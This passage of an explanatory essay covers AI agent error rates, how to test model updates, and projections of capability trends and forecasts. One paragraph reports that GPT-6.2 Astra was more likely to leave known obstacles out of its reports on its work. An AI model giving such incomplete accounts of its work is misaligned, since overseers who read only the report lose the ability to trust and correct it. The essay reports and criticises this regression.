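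Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither had really been checking whether numbers were prime. They are right about capability, but a firm that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would still have seen most of it stop working.

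### Changes in the work

An agent's error rate can also rise when neither the model nor its software has changed. Suppose an agent gets 1% of ordinary refunds wrong and 6% of refunds in foreign currencies. If a tenth of refunds are in foreign currencies, its overall error rate is 1.5%. If the firm expands abroad and that share grows to 40%, the rate doubles to 3%. The $500 job described earlier had a break-even rate of 2.6%, so the firm would have to bring back human review once foreign-currency refunds passed about a third of the total.

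Users also adapt to the agent. Customers who discover that a certain excuse gets a refund may reuse it or tell others, and a random sample of this year's requests can't include the requests this produces next year. If the firm measures the error rate for each kind of request separately, it can recalculate the average when the mix changes, but only continued sampling will catch new kinds of request.

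### Testing a replacement

The most efficient way to compare two versions is to run both on the same requests and look at the ones where their results differ. Suppose the old version gets nine of 300 requests wrong and the new one gets four wrong. The new version has fixed eight errors and introduced three, and both versions get one request wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur 23% of the time, so the apparent improvement may be chance. The firm should read the three new errors before the totals, since one of them may be of a kind it had declared intolerable. It should also run the old version twice to see how many differences appear without any update.

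A model's overall error rate can fall even as it gets worse at one kind of work. Suppose the old version errs on 2% of both ordinary and foreign refunds, while the new one errs on 1% of ordinary refunds and 6% of foreign ones. If foreign refunds are a tenth of the total, the overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. But if an ordinary error costs $500 and a foreign one $2,000, the average loss per request rises from $13 to $16.50. A random sample of 300 requests would contain about 30 foreign ones, and the new version would have a 16% chance of getting all 30 right. The firm needs a larger sample of foreign refunds to detect the problem reliably.

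GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November 2026, seems to be a real case of a leading model getting worse in one respect. It led all models on Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions described earlier. According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model and its smaller version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of aligned behaviour but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious regression for unsupervised use because an agent's report is often the only thing anyone reads.

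In a second post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the model excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he collected was negative. These are opinions, not results from a controlled test, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

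Developers look for such regressions. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it uses its deception tests primarily to check for them. But a developer's tests can't include every customer's requests.

A history of harmless updates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a firm has been through five updates, none of which made its agent worse, and it checked thousands of requests after each. The firm still has only five observations of what an update does. The chance that the next three updates will all be harmless is 6/9, or about 67%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of how often updates cause harm. Knowing that suppliers test their models should raise that estimate, though nobody can say by how much.

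### Two projections of error rates

Next year's models will probably fail less often, and we can roughly project how much less from the series reported earlier. Both projections here illustrate what would happen if a trend continued, and are not forecasts.

One starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, measured in spring 2026. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, as Newsroom America notes. After m months the horizon would be

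3.1 hours × 2^(m/4)

which is about 25 hours, or three working days, after a year.

The other starts from OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours. Percentages can't grow by a constant amount for ever, so the projection uses the odds of success, p / (1 − p), which have no upper limit. Success rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, so the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85 in seven months. At the same pace they would grow by

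2.85^(12/7) ≈ 6.0

in a year. Odds of 0.85 × 6.0, or 5.1, correspond to a success rate of 84% in October 2027. About one task in six would still fail.

| Pace of progress | 80% horizon, spring 2027 | Success on OpenAI's 2–4 hour tasks, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 9 hours | 68% |
| Unchanged | 25 hours | 84% |
| Twice as fast | 198 hours | 97% |

The two projections imply almost the same rate of improvement. If METR's curve keeps the slope from the earlier worked case (0.85), three doublings of the horizon multiply the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 8^0.85, or 5.9. The projections lead to different error rates because they start from different error rates. On METR's three-hour tasks, failures would fall from 20% to about 4%, while on OpenAI's they would fall from 54% to 16%.

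If the 80% horizon reached 25 hours, models would still be highly reliable only on short tasks. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would grow from about four minutes to about half an hour.

### What would make the projections wrong

The projection would be hard to confirm even if it came true. An 80% horizon of 25 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 120 hours, and METR's spring suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more. Lee points out that intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 make it unclear whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical accident.

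Broader indexes agree fairly well with the assumed pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points double the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon after a year would be about 22 hours at Epoch's pace and about 30 at OpenAI's.

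But the indexes have the same bias as METR's older tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. A projection based on code may therefore overstate how much agents that write contracts will improve.

The workplace projection is based on only two months, and OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The 46% starting point may also be too high. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier marked as uncertain. If the newer figures also leave them out, and many of those tasks failed, the true starting point is lower.

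Impossible requests would lower the projection further. If they make up 15% of tasks, as in the earlier example, applying the same method to the remaining tasks gives an overall success rate of 76% in October 2027.

The four-to-eight-hour tasks give a more direct reason to expect at least one of these trends to change. Their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so their odds of success grew even faster, and at that pace the success rate would reach 83% by October 2027. If the trends continued to the end of 2027, agents would be doing better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That would be surprising unless the shorter tasks were harder in some other way.

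Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this. Some of that acceleration is already in the series projected here, so the last row of the table, which doubles the pace again, assumes a further speed-up.

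Safety pauses could slow progress, though perhaps less than they appear to. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

### What forecasters expect

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Growing from Mythos Preview's three hours to eight requires less than one and a half doublings, which would take about half a year at the pace of recent years. But the experts' date implies a doubling time of roughly three years, and the superforecasters' date implies about a year and a half.

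If these forecasts are about tasks like METR's, they look much too slow. Nobody can score the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 yet, but the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The dates are more plausible for ordinary work. Naam estimates OpenAI's workplace 80% horizon at 16 minutes, so reaching eight hours would require a 30-fold increase, or almost five doublings. If each doubling took five months, as estimated earlier for the workplace 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in late 2028. It seems to be growing more slowly, so 2030 would not be surprising.

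The forecasts of the fastest progress depend on AI speeding up its own development, with better models producing still better ones. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

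Their strongest evidence is METR's report on Anthropic, which surprised even informed observers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The public can't check most of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam says Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Cotra herself called for far more and better evidence. A factor of two over the past year seems likely, but it gives little reason to expect the factor to keep growing.

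Naam expects slower progress mainly because AI does worse on real work than on tests. He calculates that the original 2025 version of *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that without data at 95% or 99% nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

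Marcus is right about the missing data. But in METR's model, success on a fixed task rises as the 50% horizon grows, unless the curve of success against task length also flattens, as it appeared to do in 2025. The longer horizon is some evidence that reliability on short tasks has improved, but a poor measure of how much.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, thinks each added nine of reliability, such as from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the last. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called this the "march of nines" and said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said Tesla had gone through perhaps two or three nines in his five years there.

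If the amount of work per year is constant, the claim implies that the error rate falls tenfold at regular intervals. The projection for OpenAI's tasks has nearly the same form, because at high success rates the odds of success are roughly one divided by the error rate. If those odds rose sixfold per year, agents would reach 90% on two-to-four-hour tasks in early 2028, 99% in mid-2029 and 99.9% in autumn 2030, so each additional nine would take about 15 months.

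There is little evidence on whether real agents will follow such a schedule. The evidence from Tesla is one person's account of one product. Most tests of agents don't provide useful evidence either, since even GPT-5.5 had not reached the first nine, a 90% success rate, on τ-bench.

On a much simpler task, Sinha and colleagues' addition test, the best models without reasoning got about 3.7% of additions wrong, and GPT-5 with reasoning got about 0.01% wrong, if errors were equally likely at every step. The change of method therefore added about two and a half nines almost at once. The task was narrow and easy to check, so this result shows only that each extra nine doesn't always take the same effort.

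Reducing errors could also become more expensive as they get rarer. At a 10% error rate, a developer sees one failure in every ten runs on average and can study what went wrong. At 0.1%, it takes a thousand runs on average to see one. Each tenfold cut in the error rate also takes ten times as many error-free runs to prove. If a program can grade the runs, machines can do this testing around the clock at low cost. Infobae reports that OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May. But when a person has to judge each result, as with a contract or a research plan, cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% will probably cost much more than cutting them from 10% to 1%.
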